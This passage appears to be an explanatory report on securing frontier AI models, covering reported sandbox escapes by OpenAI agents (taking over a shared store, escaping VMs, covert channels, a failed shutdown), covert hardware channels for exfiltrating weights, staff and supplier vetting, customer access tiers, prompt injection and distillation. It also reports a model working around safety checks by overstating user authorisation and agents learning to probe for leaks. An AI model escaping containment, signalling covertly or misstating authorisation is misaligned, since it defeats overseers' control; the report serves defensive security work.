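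Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, possibly as part of the September incident. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when he wrote.

### Training without the internet

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It described the new arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company now trains these models and runs most evaluations without access to the live internet. Instead, the models can search and browse a large collection of stored web pages, which OpenAI calls an offline world. The agents still have browsers and can run code, but they can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

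This restriction removes the most obvious route to other people's systems, though the models may learn less about websites that change or respond to their actions. According to Diario TI, OpenAI will keep the restriction until its safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said what improvements that would take.

OpenAI kept some connections in its training environment for collecting measurements, recording logs and checking identities, so the environment is not air-gapped. It then had teams of agents, using its models with the strongest cybersecurity skills, attack isolated copies of the infrastructure. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited forms of internet access.

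The agents also escaped from hardened virtual machines and found flaws in open-source software that other companies use. When OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines on shared hosts to communicate, they did so through covert channels. OpenAI has since patched software, tightened its network rules and reported the flaws to the suppliers.

These tests were harsher than an ordinary training run in one respect, because OpenAI gave the agents code and configuration details. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the tests revealed no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitoring. The agents may still have found routes that were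 difficult to use or easy to detect. Given the September shutdown failure, a detectable route is reassuring only if the operator can stop the agent quickly.

By November, OpenAI was presenting isolation as one of several protections. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes using sandboxes during research alongside alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that block misuse.

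### Poor configuration or capable models

One interpretation of these incidents is that the environments were badly configured and competent isolation would have contained the models. A lot of evidence supports this. OpenAI gave many containers the same login to a service that could reach the internet. Its staff left an evaluation running after an alert, and the company resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the shared store. Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured. OpenAI's first repairs, such as blocking outgoing connections and removing the store, are standard security measures that it could have taken earlier.

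The other interpretation is that configuration errors are normal in any large system and that capable models will find them. The September incident supports this view because it happened after OpenAI had paused training, redesigned its controls and attracted worldwide attention, when it had strong reasons to get the network rules right. Some of the July flaws were also previously unknown, so careful configuration would not have revealed them. OpenAI adds in its technical report that production environments, the live systems that customers use, change rapidly and that several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

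The risk of escape also grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of escaping, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents escapes is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. With 10,000 agents it is more than 99.9%. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Real agents are not independent, since they share the same model and environment. But in July they could also share what they found, so one success helped hundreds of others.

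Agents that could not solve their tasks had more reason to keep looking. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had made its research model more likely to probe its surroundings, because probing sometimes earned a reward. A leaky sandbox is therefore especially harmful during training, because the model can learn to look for leaks.

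OpenAI reports that instructions can reduce this behaviour. In preliminary experiments with the software and instructions from its coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This reduction depends on the model following the instructions. A misaligned model might ignore them, and a hostile customer could try to override them, so the sandbox has to work in those cases too.

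Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found the July breach worrying both for what the models could do and for the weakness of OpenAI's internal controls, which seems right. Poor configuration explains much of what happened, but that is little reason to expect better results in future, because operators will keep making mistakes and models will get better at finding them. The safest response is to remove connections and shared services wherever possible, so that operators have fewer to misconfigure.

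### What the incidents imply for an isolated facility

The environments in these incidents used software to separate systems that remained physically connected, and none was a purpose-built, air-gapped facility. The incidents are therefore evidence about software isolation and provide little evidence about how well physical isolation would work. If OpenAI's machines had had no cable or radio link to the outside, the same flaws in the store could not have put agents on the internet. The agents could still have exchanged messages, taken over servers and perhaps reached other customers' data or the weights.

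Physical isolation is also expensive for a company that does research. According to the Lowyat.NET news report *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues that air-gapping would require research teams to be stationed at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would be worth it. The SL5 draft's encrypted links between sites would avoid some of this cost. This is less of a problem for an inference facility, because few people need to work with its machines.

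Such a facility could still offer customers an agent that runs code. It could put the sandboxes on separate physical machines that could reach the weights only through a narrow channel for requests and answers. Each sandbox could have its own read-only copy of the software it needs, which would remove the kind of shared store that agents used in July. The operator could destroy the sandbox after every task, so one agent could not leave messages or programs for the next. The law firm's agent would lose access to live websites and any package the operator had not included, but it could still search the contracts.

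Comer and Young's rule against software updates would prevent the frequent changes that create new configuration errors, and engineers could test one fixed set of rules for months before opening the facility. But it would also leave kernel flaws unpatched, like the one that agents exploited on 19 July, and a capable model might find such a flaw before anyone published it. A container alone is therefore not enough to isolate a model's code, and the operator also needs a plan for shutting down and replacing the sandbox machines if their isolation fails.

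## The building, the staff and the suppliers

A thief who reaches a server in person can attach a device to it or carry off its disks, and no sandbox or network filter will prevent that. Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of the SL5 draft on ICD 705, the rules US intelligence agencies follow when building rooms for their most closely guarded secrets. The draft applies these rules to the weights and other protected secrets instead of classified information, and replaces government clearances with ones the company issues.

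The draft applies only some of these rules. A laboratory guarding only against the theft of weights and encryption keys probably needs fewer of them than one also guarding against sabotage, models acting on their own and the loss of research ideas.

### From the fence to the rack

Anyone going to the machines that hold the weights, such as a technician repairing a cooling pump, first passes the fence, the building's entrance and a controlled area inside. Each layer gives the guards another chance to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the protected rooms, called Red Zones. Every computer with a network path to protected information has to be in a Red Zone. Areas without such a path, such as the reception desk, can be Black Zones, which don't need the same protection even if they are in the same building.

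The entrance to a Red Zone is a small lobby between two interlocking doors. The technician has to prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them. Phones and smartwatches stay outside because the draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. All the equipment in the room must connect by cable, and staff must remove or disable any wireless parts. An employee with the highest clearance escorts the technician throughout and logs everything they do.

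The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing to stop people outside from overhearing conversations. The draft allows windows only where safety codes require them. Motion sensors cover the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secrets are accessible in the room, or 15 minutes if staff have locked them in approved containers. Staff can't lock a running server in an approved container, so an AI data centre would probably need the 5-minute response, and therefore guards on the site or very close to it.

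Any cable carrying traffic from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone has to run through a hardened pipe with alarms. The ordinary rules for secret rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to encrypted traffic between buildings. A laboratory could hardly lay such a pipe between two cities, so its long-distance links would depend mainly on encryption.

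A data centre is harder to seal than an office because it needs more power and cooling. The barrier around a Red Zone has to stay intact wherever a pipe, duct or power cable passes through it. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share. They would let the company's own chief security officer or site manager approve the rooms, but they ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI developers. The prototypes could show which of these rules are practical for a whole data centre.

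### Signals that escape from the hardware

Computers give off radio waves and heat, and the power they draw changes with the work they do. An outsider who measures these effects may be able to infer a secret, such as an encryption key, without any help from inside. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements. Independent researchers can't easily check this, because chip makers keep their designs private.

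A program inside can also vary these effects deliberately to send a message, which makes them a covert channel. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems*, a survey by Miketic, Dhananjay and Salman (2023), collects the rates that researchers have achieved. The table adds how long it would take to send out a 256-bit key and a terabyte of uncompressed weights at each rate, using the earlier formula for exfiltration time.

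| Channel tested | Published rate | Time for a key | Time for 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, between neighbouring desktop computers | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | Over 100 million years |
| Power supply shared by two circuit boards | 3–6 bits per second | About a minute | 40,000–85,000 years |
| Power lines, measured at a building's electrical panel | About 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
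| Power line, measured beside the computer | Up to 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 250 years |
| Radio emissions, with an antenna beside the computer | 100,000 bits per second | 3 milliseconds | 2.5 years |

Most of these channels are far too slow for stealing the weights but fast enough for stealing a decryption key, which could be all that a thief with a copy of the encrypted weights still needs.

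The radio channel is more worrying. If the thief compressed the weights eightfold, sending them would take less than four months instead of 2.5 years, and an SL5 adversary could easily wait that long. The researchers also tested the channel from a neighbouring office, through 15 centimetres of concrete. However, they used desktop computers, and a hall full of accelerators would produce far more interference. It would also contain many more machines that could transmit, so the rate could be lower or higher.

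These experiments also start from conditions that favour the attacker. According to *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), such an attack requires malicious software already on a machine inside, a receiver within range, and no interference with the signal.

Shielding weakens the signal before it reaches a receiver. For machines in weight enclaves that process protected models, Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of the power gets out. For radio waves in open air, this is roughly like moving the receiver from 1 metre away to 100 kilometres. Shielding around the whole room adds a further barrier, and separate equipment conditions the power supply so that outsiders cannot read the machines' activity from the power lines.

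Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. A lower figure would presumably make them cheaper and easier to cool. Miketic and colleagues warn that shielding doesn't guarantee protection, because researchers have established covert channels despite various kinds of shielding. Operators can also monitor machines for suspicious activity, but they will find it hard to set a threshold that catches hidden signals without also flagging ordinary work. Distance also helps, so a wide controlled area around a facility's Red Zones gives some protection even if a rack leaks.

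### Staff with access to the weights

Attackers have breached physically separated networks. Park and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010 and a breach of South Korea's defence ministry in 2016, and they say attackers can get into such networks through suppliers or by deceiving staff. Separation still seems worthwhile. Park and colleagues also cite official reports that security incidents in South Korea fell significantly after separation became mandatory.

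The SL5 draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Main checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
| 3 | The above, plus reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The above, plus interviews with the employee and referees, and notice of travel |
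| 5 | The above, plus intensive monitoring, special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. The difference is small, so the extra protection at level 5 must come mainly from the interviews and the monitoring between checks.

Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Staffing a room day and night under this rule takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The rule makes it harder for one person to act alone, but it also increases the number of people with the highest access. Comer and Young prefer a site with very few staff, which would be hard to combine with a room that people occupy around the clock.

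Two people also have to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys, including operations done from a keyboard. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be at level 5. The system can enforce joint approval by splitting a key in two, so that neither person can use it alone. An intelligence agency would then have to recruit or deceive two employees. NIST's guidance suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

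Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough. Their disclosure form is modelled on the one for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it can legally use. They also question whether companies could carry out the monitoring in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, and ask how companies could screen foreign citizens to the same standard. California's laws are a serious obstacle because the draft gives San Francisco as an example of where a laboratory might have an office on the SL5 network.

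The government could help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) likewise concludes that the highest levels of protection may need government support. Government vetting has limits too, and IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

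Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study the protection of research ideas rather than weights. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence operations and other non-technical threats highly feasible for every kind of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees can also give ideas away by accident in a casual conversation or a conference talk. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it, but this makes collaboration harder. At the highest levels of security, a laboratory might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication.

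An inference facility avoids much of this, because its operators need to know how to run the model but not how the developer trained it. If it serves a government, its staff could also hold government security clearances. Relying on private vetting is a much greater weakness for a laboratory with hundreds of researchers.

### Hardware that arrives already compromised

Vetting employees doesn't protect against components that were altered before delivery. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems as well as chips. It considers components made in China especially risky and recommends that Western governments move production to more trusted places, but adds that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

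Guo and Tomlinson found that demand had concentrated the hardware supply, but Regan's *Strengthening ICT Supply Chains* (2026), written for an industry association, describes a broader and more fragmented group of suppliers than older data centres had. Both can be true if few companies make the accelerators and many make the equipment around them. Regan adds that operators struggle to find staff who know how to assess suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues want security requirements to apply to subcontractors too, and ask buyers to investigate suppliers several steps up the chain.

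Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, a laboratory has to test a sample to check that the security features work, for instance that a chip rejects unsigned firmware and keeps the rest of the server out of its memory. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

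Sampling works well if a whole batch is faulty but badly if an attacker has altered only a few chips. Suppose 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are compromised. A sample of 100 chips has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and the laboratory would have to test about 2,600 to raise this to 95%. The tests must also detect the alteration, and a well-hidden one could leave every security feature working normally.

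Buying from two suppliers can help, depending on how the laboratory connects the equipment. The two encryption devices on a link between sites work in series, so an attacker has to defeat both. But if half the accelerators came from one maker and half from another, each half would hold unencrypted weights while computing, and an attacker could attack whichever product was weaker. A second supplier of accelerators therefore protects against shortages more than against theft. Connecting devices in series also makes a link less reliable, because it stops if either device fails. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide how much spare equipment such links need.

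New security features must be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the maker sends the design to the factory, because the maker cannot change the circuits afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues want the features written into purchase contracts while the chip's architecture is still under discussion. They are not sure that suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses all its other protections. The US government runs a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies need a government contract to use it, and the draft suggests using it for only some components. For the accelerators themselves, a laboratory has little choice but to trust the maker and its factory. A government could inspect these more thoroughly than most customers could.

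### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Around 60 services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Two days after the strikes, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery.

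Cloud companies prepare for failures by dividing a region into separate zones, so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. This protects against accidents better than against an enemy who can attack several places at once. Drone strikes on Amazon facilities seriously affected two of the three zones in one region. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the damaged sites, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Drones damaged Amazon facilities in the UAE and Bahrain*.

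An air gap would not have reduced the damage. The attackers didn't need to enter the buildings, and an attack on the cooling, transformers or generators outside can be enough to shut a data centre down. A strike doesn't give the attacker the weights, but it can slow a competitor down, which is the other aim Thiergart attributes to rival states.

Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported US military and intelligence operations. RAND recommends its isolated inference facilities for national security work, so they could attract similar attacks. Data centres are also costly to conceal, according to Brookings. Reinforced or underground construction, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones.

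Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reported that AWS recommended customers move their work to other regions after the strikes. Customers of an isolated facility could do this only if a second one already existed, with its own chips, trained staff and copy of the weights. That copy would be another target for thieves. One compromise would be to encrypt the weights at the second site and keep the key elsewhere until it is needed. The site would take longer to start up, but a thief who broke in before the key arrived would get only an encrypted file. For an emergency service, such a backup seems necessary despite the cost.

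### A model inside the building

Most of the physical measures also restrict a model that tries to get out. A model that took over a server would have no wireless network to join, because the room contains no radio equipment, and every cable leads to a known place. The ban on cameras and microphones, meant to prevent eavesdropping, also stops the model from watching or listening to the staff. The model could still try to send signals through its hardware's emissions, but only a nearby accomplice with a receiver could pick them up.

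Staff still have to read what the model writes, and the model might persuade them to help it. They also carry storage devices in and out when a transfer exceeds the cap on outgoing data. A single device can hold several terabytes, enough for a complete copy of many models. The two-person rule requires two people to approve the transfer, but they may not know everything on the device. The rule works best against one dishonest employee. If both people trust a misleading file that the model produced, the second person adds little protection. In that case, an independent check of the contents on a machine the model cannot reach would be more useful than a third person's approval.

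People on site can also cut the power. A manual switch that no software controls would be a useful last resort when an automatic shutdown fails, as it did in OpenAI's September incident, but the staff would have to know when to use it. NIST warns that requiring two people to approve an action can be risky in an emergency that needs an immediate response. A facility could let one authorised person switch the machines off and require two to start them again. The controls for power and cooling should also be on a separate network, so that a model cannot interfere with them.

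## Deciding which customers may use the model, and for what

Customers use the model remotely, so fences and staff vetting do not cover them. The operator has to decide which customers may send requests, what they may use the model for, and when to cut them off. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built detailed systems for this because their newest models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both companies run ordinary cloud services, but an isolated facility would need most of the same measures.

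### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a security company wants a model to help it test a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission. The work involves trying to break in, so the same requests from somebody else could be the start of an attack.

The operator first needs to know who is requesting access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires details of both the organisation and the person applying. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, Anthropic also checks some users' identity documents and selfies, which its partner Persona stores. These checks create another collection of sensitive data, outside the data centre.

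The applicant then describes its work and confirms that it meets security requirements. Anthropic considers what the organisation does, whether a government could compel it to share its access, and who the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. RAND recommends its isolated facilities for national security work, so their operators would need different rules.

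Approval covers only the stated purpose. A security company would need separate approval from Anthropic to test its customers' systems. Its own staff would have to operate the model, and a hospital that hired it would receive only finished work, such as a report or corrected code.

Staff log in with a hardware key, a small device that proves it is present by answering a fresh challenge from the real website. This protects them from fake login pages, which can steal passwords. OpenAI requires a hardware key from individuals who join Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity customers, and disables their password and text message logins.

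Programs usually log in with an API key, a long secret string that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic wants members of its entry tier to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, each key expires after seven days, so a stolen one works for a week at most.

The company's administrator chooses which employees and projects get the new access. OpenAI leaves it off by default, and with its newer models a program has to enable it in each request, so an agent doing routine programming does not get the extra capabilities by accident.

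Agents also need permissions for each task. In the hospital test, these might let the agent contact only the listed machines and require it to ask a person before doing anything that could interrupt patient care. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked frameworks for such permissions third in importance, one place above confidential computing.

The gateway then applies the customer's limits to every request. A company testing one hospital does not need a million answers, so its limit can be low. The gateway also filters and logs requests. Guo and Tomlinson argue that occasional audits are no longer enough because AI systems change so often, and they call for automated logging wherever the system handles data.

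The operator can later narrow or withdraw a customer's access. The change takes effect quickly only if the gateway checks every request against the current list of customers. Otherwise, an agent that has already logged in could keep working.

### Identity checks over a one-way link

A data diode on the facility's incoming link complicates login, because the facility cannot use that link to send back the challenge that a hardware key would normally sign. Instead, the customer's device could sign each request together with a serial number. The facility would check the signature and reject any serial number it had seen before, so an attacker could not record a valid request and reuse it.

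An ordinary website outside the facility could handle logins instead, but anyone who took over the website could then pose as any customer.

The list of approved customers has to change even if the software never does. The operator could send signed updates to the list through the incoming link, requiring two people to approve adding a customer but only one to approve a removal.

### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

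OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical" (*Path to Astra*, 1 September 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit access to its advanced cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get these at first.

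OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and also puts filters around them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on advanced requests such as combining several flaws into one attack. The model completed 1.5% of the requests with the filters on and only 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For openly dangerous requests, nearly all of the protection therefore came from the training.

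Filters matter more when somebody jailbreaks a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its training. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters or later monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk.

The table shows the levels of access in late November 2026.

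| Level | Who can apply | Treatment of cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards on all models |
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults with a paid plan | Fewer refusals on some models, but standard safeguards on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

Customers need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model. In September, OpenAI expected to give Blue customers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities after the first testers had received it. In late November, it was still working on this.

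### Anthropic's release of one model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Fable's cyber filter has two stages. A small detector reads Fable's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second AI model. The second model combines the detector's assessment with its own to decide whether to block the exchange. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's services.

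| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | General public | Vetted individuals and organisations, initially only in the US |
| Finding flaws in source code | Available | Available |
| Writing exploits and testing networks by attacking them | Passed to a weaker model | Available to approved security customers |
| Research and development in the life sciences | Passed to a weaker model | Available to approved life scientists |

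With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 222 of 410 attempts on flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Fable's filters intervened in every cyber evaluation Anthropic tried, so it concludes that Fable is hardly more useful for attacks than Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls jailbreaking the filters "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

The filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions than with the previous version, partly because Fable is now allowed to look for flaws.

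At first, only the life sciences programme offered Mythos 5.1 directly. In October, Anthropic added the model to its cyber programme and divided the programme into three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in the Specialized tier. By late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* had succeeded Mythos 5.1, again with a public version that uses the same weights.

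Using one set of weights is simple and cheap, but it makes the safeguards easier to remove. A thief who stole the weights would have Mythos rather than the safeguarded Fable. An intruder who could change an account's tier in the customer database might get the same capabilities without stealing the weights, so the database needs nearly as much protection as the weights. With a separately trained model like GPT-5.6-Cyber, the operator can keep the more dangerous version in an isolated facility and the ordinary one in a commercial data centre.

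### What restricted access achieves

Restricting access mainly helps by reducing the number of people who could use the model to do harm. A small customer base is also easier to monitor. If a facility has 50 customers and its staff know what each one does, they can ask why a hospital's security team has started studying the control systems of a power station.

Verifying customers' identities also deters misuse, because customers know that investigators could trace an attack back to them and that the operator could cut them off. This deters a security company with a reputation to protect much more than a spy using somebody else's identity.

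An operator's ability to investigate misuse depends on who keeps the records. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default, but many customers do not want a supplier to store their work. Its planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems still look for misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. This seems reasonable when a stranger has taken over an account, but if the customer is the suspect, the operator would need a copy of the evidence that the customer cannot delete.

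Withdrawing a customer's access stops further requests, but the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced. If the model has written a working exploit, for example, the customer can still use it after losing access.

### Approved customers, stolen accounts and misled agents

Approving an organisation means trusting many people whom the operator has never met. In June 2026, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). If each gave 20 employees access, 4,000 people could use the model. If only one in 1,000 of them were willing to misuse it, that would be four people.

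A dishonest employee is hard to catch because attacks and authorised tests look alike. The security company may have permission to test one hospital, and the employee may claim that the permission covers another. The model cannot verify this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than another of its models, Claude Opus 5. The operator should therefore store the list of authorised targets outside the model and enforce it through the network.

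Rare misbehaviour also adds up. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but that could still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs.

Hardware keys make it much harder to steal an account, but malicious software on an employee's computer can wait until the employee has logged in and then send its own requests. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests from programs only if they come from approved network addresses. This stops a thief who has copied a credential to another machine, but not one who controls the employee's computer. A facility could limit the damage further by ending sessions quickly and requiring the key again before sensitive tasks. Shared logins are a particular problem because the log records only the account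 that sent a request, not the person.

A customer's agent can also do harm without a thief or a dishonest employee. Suppose the law firm's agent reads a contract in which the other side has hidden an instruction to email them the firm's notes, an attack called prompt injection. The agent has a valid login and the firm has passed every check, so the request looks legitimate to the gateway. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most resistant model so far on an outside test of such attacks, but it is not immune. Narrow permissions are more dependable. If the agent can read contracts but cannot send email, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

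### Distillation

Distillation, or training a copy on a model's answers, is the main way to take the model's capabilities without access to its weights. The copy is usually imperfect and covers only the subjects the thief asked about, but making it can be much cheaper than developing those abilities independently. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that they can release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards.

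A rough calculation shows why this is hard to prevent. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost a thief about $50,000, plus a small charge for the questions. If the thief spread the questions over 2,000 accounts and 30 days, each account would send about 17 a day, which looks like ordinary use.

The defences that protect the weights hardly help. A cap of 1 megabit per second, which would delay the theft of a trillion-parameter model by 93 days, would let all these answers out in under five hours. If the thief had only 1% of the link, sending them would take about 20 days. Rerunning the requests on a second server would reveal nothing wrong, because the answers are genuine.

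Vetting customers makes it harder to distil a model, which means training another model on its answers. A thief who needs 2,000 accounts to collect a million answers has to get 2,000 identities past the checks, and the operator can look for accounts that share payment details or ask similar questions. In a facility with 50 approved customers, a million answers would mean 20,000 for each customer, which a sensible limit would prevent. An approved customer with a large allowance could still distil the model slowly.

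Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. A model's thinking tokens are especially valuable to a distiller because they show how the model reached its answer. Fable 5.1 closes a publicly known way of extracting them, at first only for new API accounts. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing thinking tokens before answers leave a weight enclave, which would also help.

Fable is also harder to distil because it passes risky questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Somebody trying to distil its skill at writing exploits would mostly collect the weaker model's answers. A Mythos customer would get the stronger model's answers, so the operator should watch restricted accounts for distillation more closely than public ones.

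### Who should decide on access

Developers currently make most of these decisions. They know their models best and can change the safeguards within days if somebody finds a way around them. But they have a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. Anthropic sells its own tool for finding flaws, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, so the company may have to decide whether a competitor gets the same model. Axios describes the companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

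The company that hosts the model can also affect access. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, only some customers can join Anthropic's cyber programme, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety alerts. A host could also notice when a customer refused by one developer applies to another. But the host knows less about each model than its developer does, and it earns money from every customer it accepts.

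Governments have intelligence about front companies and foreign agents that no private firm can match, and courts and legislatures can hold them to account. The US government already takes part in Anthropic's reviews for the highest tier. Export controls also interrupted access to Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A hospital in another country may therefore depend on American foreign policy for its defences. A government could also favour its own agencies or politically connected companies.

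It seems unwise to let the government, the developer or the host decide alone. The government is best placed to decide which customers nobody should supply, and the developer to judge which capabilities need restricting. The host can enforce the rules and keep the logs. Applicants would also need published criteria and an independent body to appeal to, because a refusal could put a security company at a serious disadvantage.

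### Defenders without access

The strongest complaint about narrow access comes from the cyber defenders it excludes. The leading models have refused a high share of many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Attackers may get similar capabilities elsewhere without waiting for approval.

The speed of these models makes this worse. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), while many organisations take weeks to install a patch. The few customers with access also learn about new flaws first. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine.

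Anthropic replied in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Under Project Glasswing, it began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It has also put Mythos into its partners' security products and offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

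Many defenders can benefit without using the model themselves. If the maker of a hospital's software uses the model to fix a flaw, the hospital only has to install the update. This does not help with old software that nobody maintains, or with systems that the hospital built itself.

Restricting access is much easier to justify for writing exploits than for finding flaws, because most defenders can repair a flaw without building a working attack. Anthropic's decision to let all Fable users look for flaws in source code therefore seems sensible. Restrictions also become harder to justify as other models catch up. Six months passed between the start of Glasswing and the opening of Anthropic's cyber programme to Mythos-class models, which gave the chosen organisations a considerable head start. An isolated facility could never serve more than a few customers, so everyone else would depend on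 how quickly those customers reported the flaws they found.

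## What leaves in the answers themselves

Once an operator has approved a customer, the model's answers to that customer are allowed to leave the facility. The guards check the format of the answers and the cap on outgoing data limits their volume, but neither can detect bad advice. A wrong medical recommendation or a program with a hidden fault can pass every control described so far.

No design can completely remove the risk that a model's answers will lead customers to worse decisions, because customers pay for answers that change what they do. A law firm would have no reason to ask a model about its contracts if it would sign the same ones whatever the model wrote, and an answer that can change the firm's decision can also change it for the worse. A useful model therefore can't be perfectly isolated. But some tasks require the model to have far less influence than others, and an operator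 can choose how much to allow.

### From a single bit to an agent

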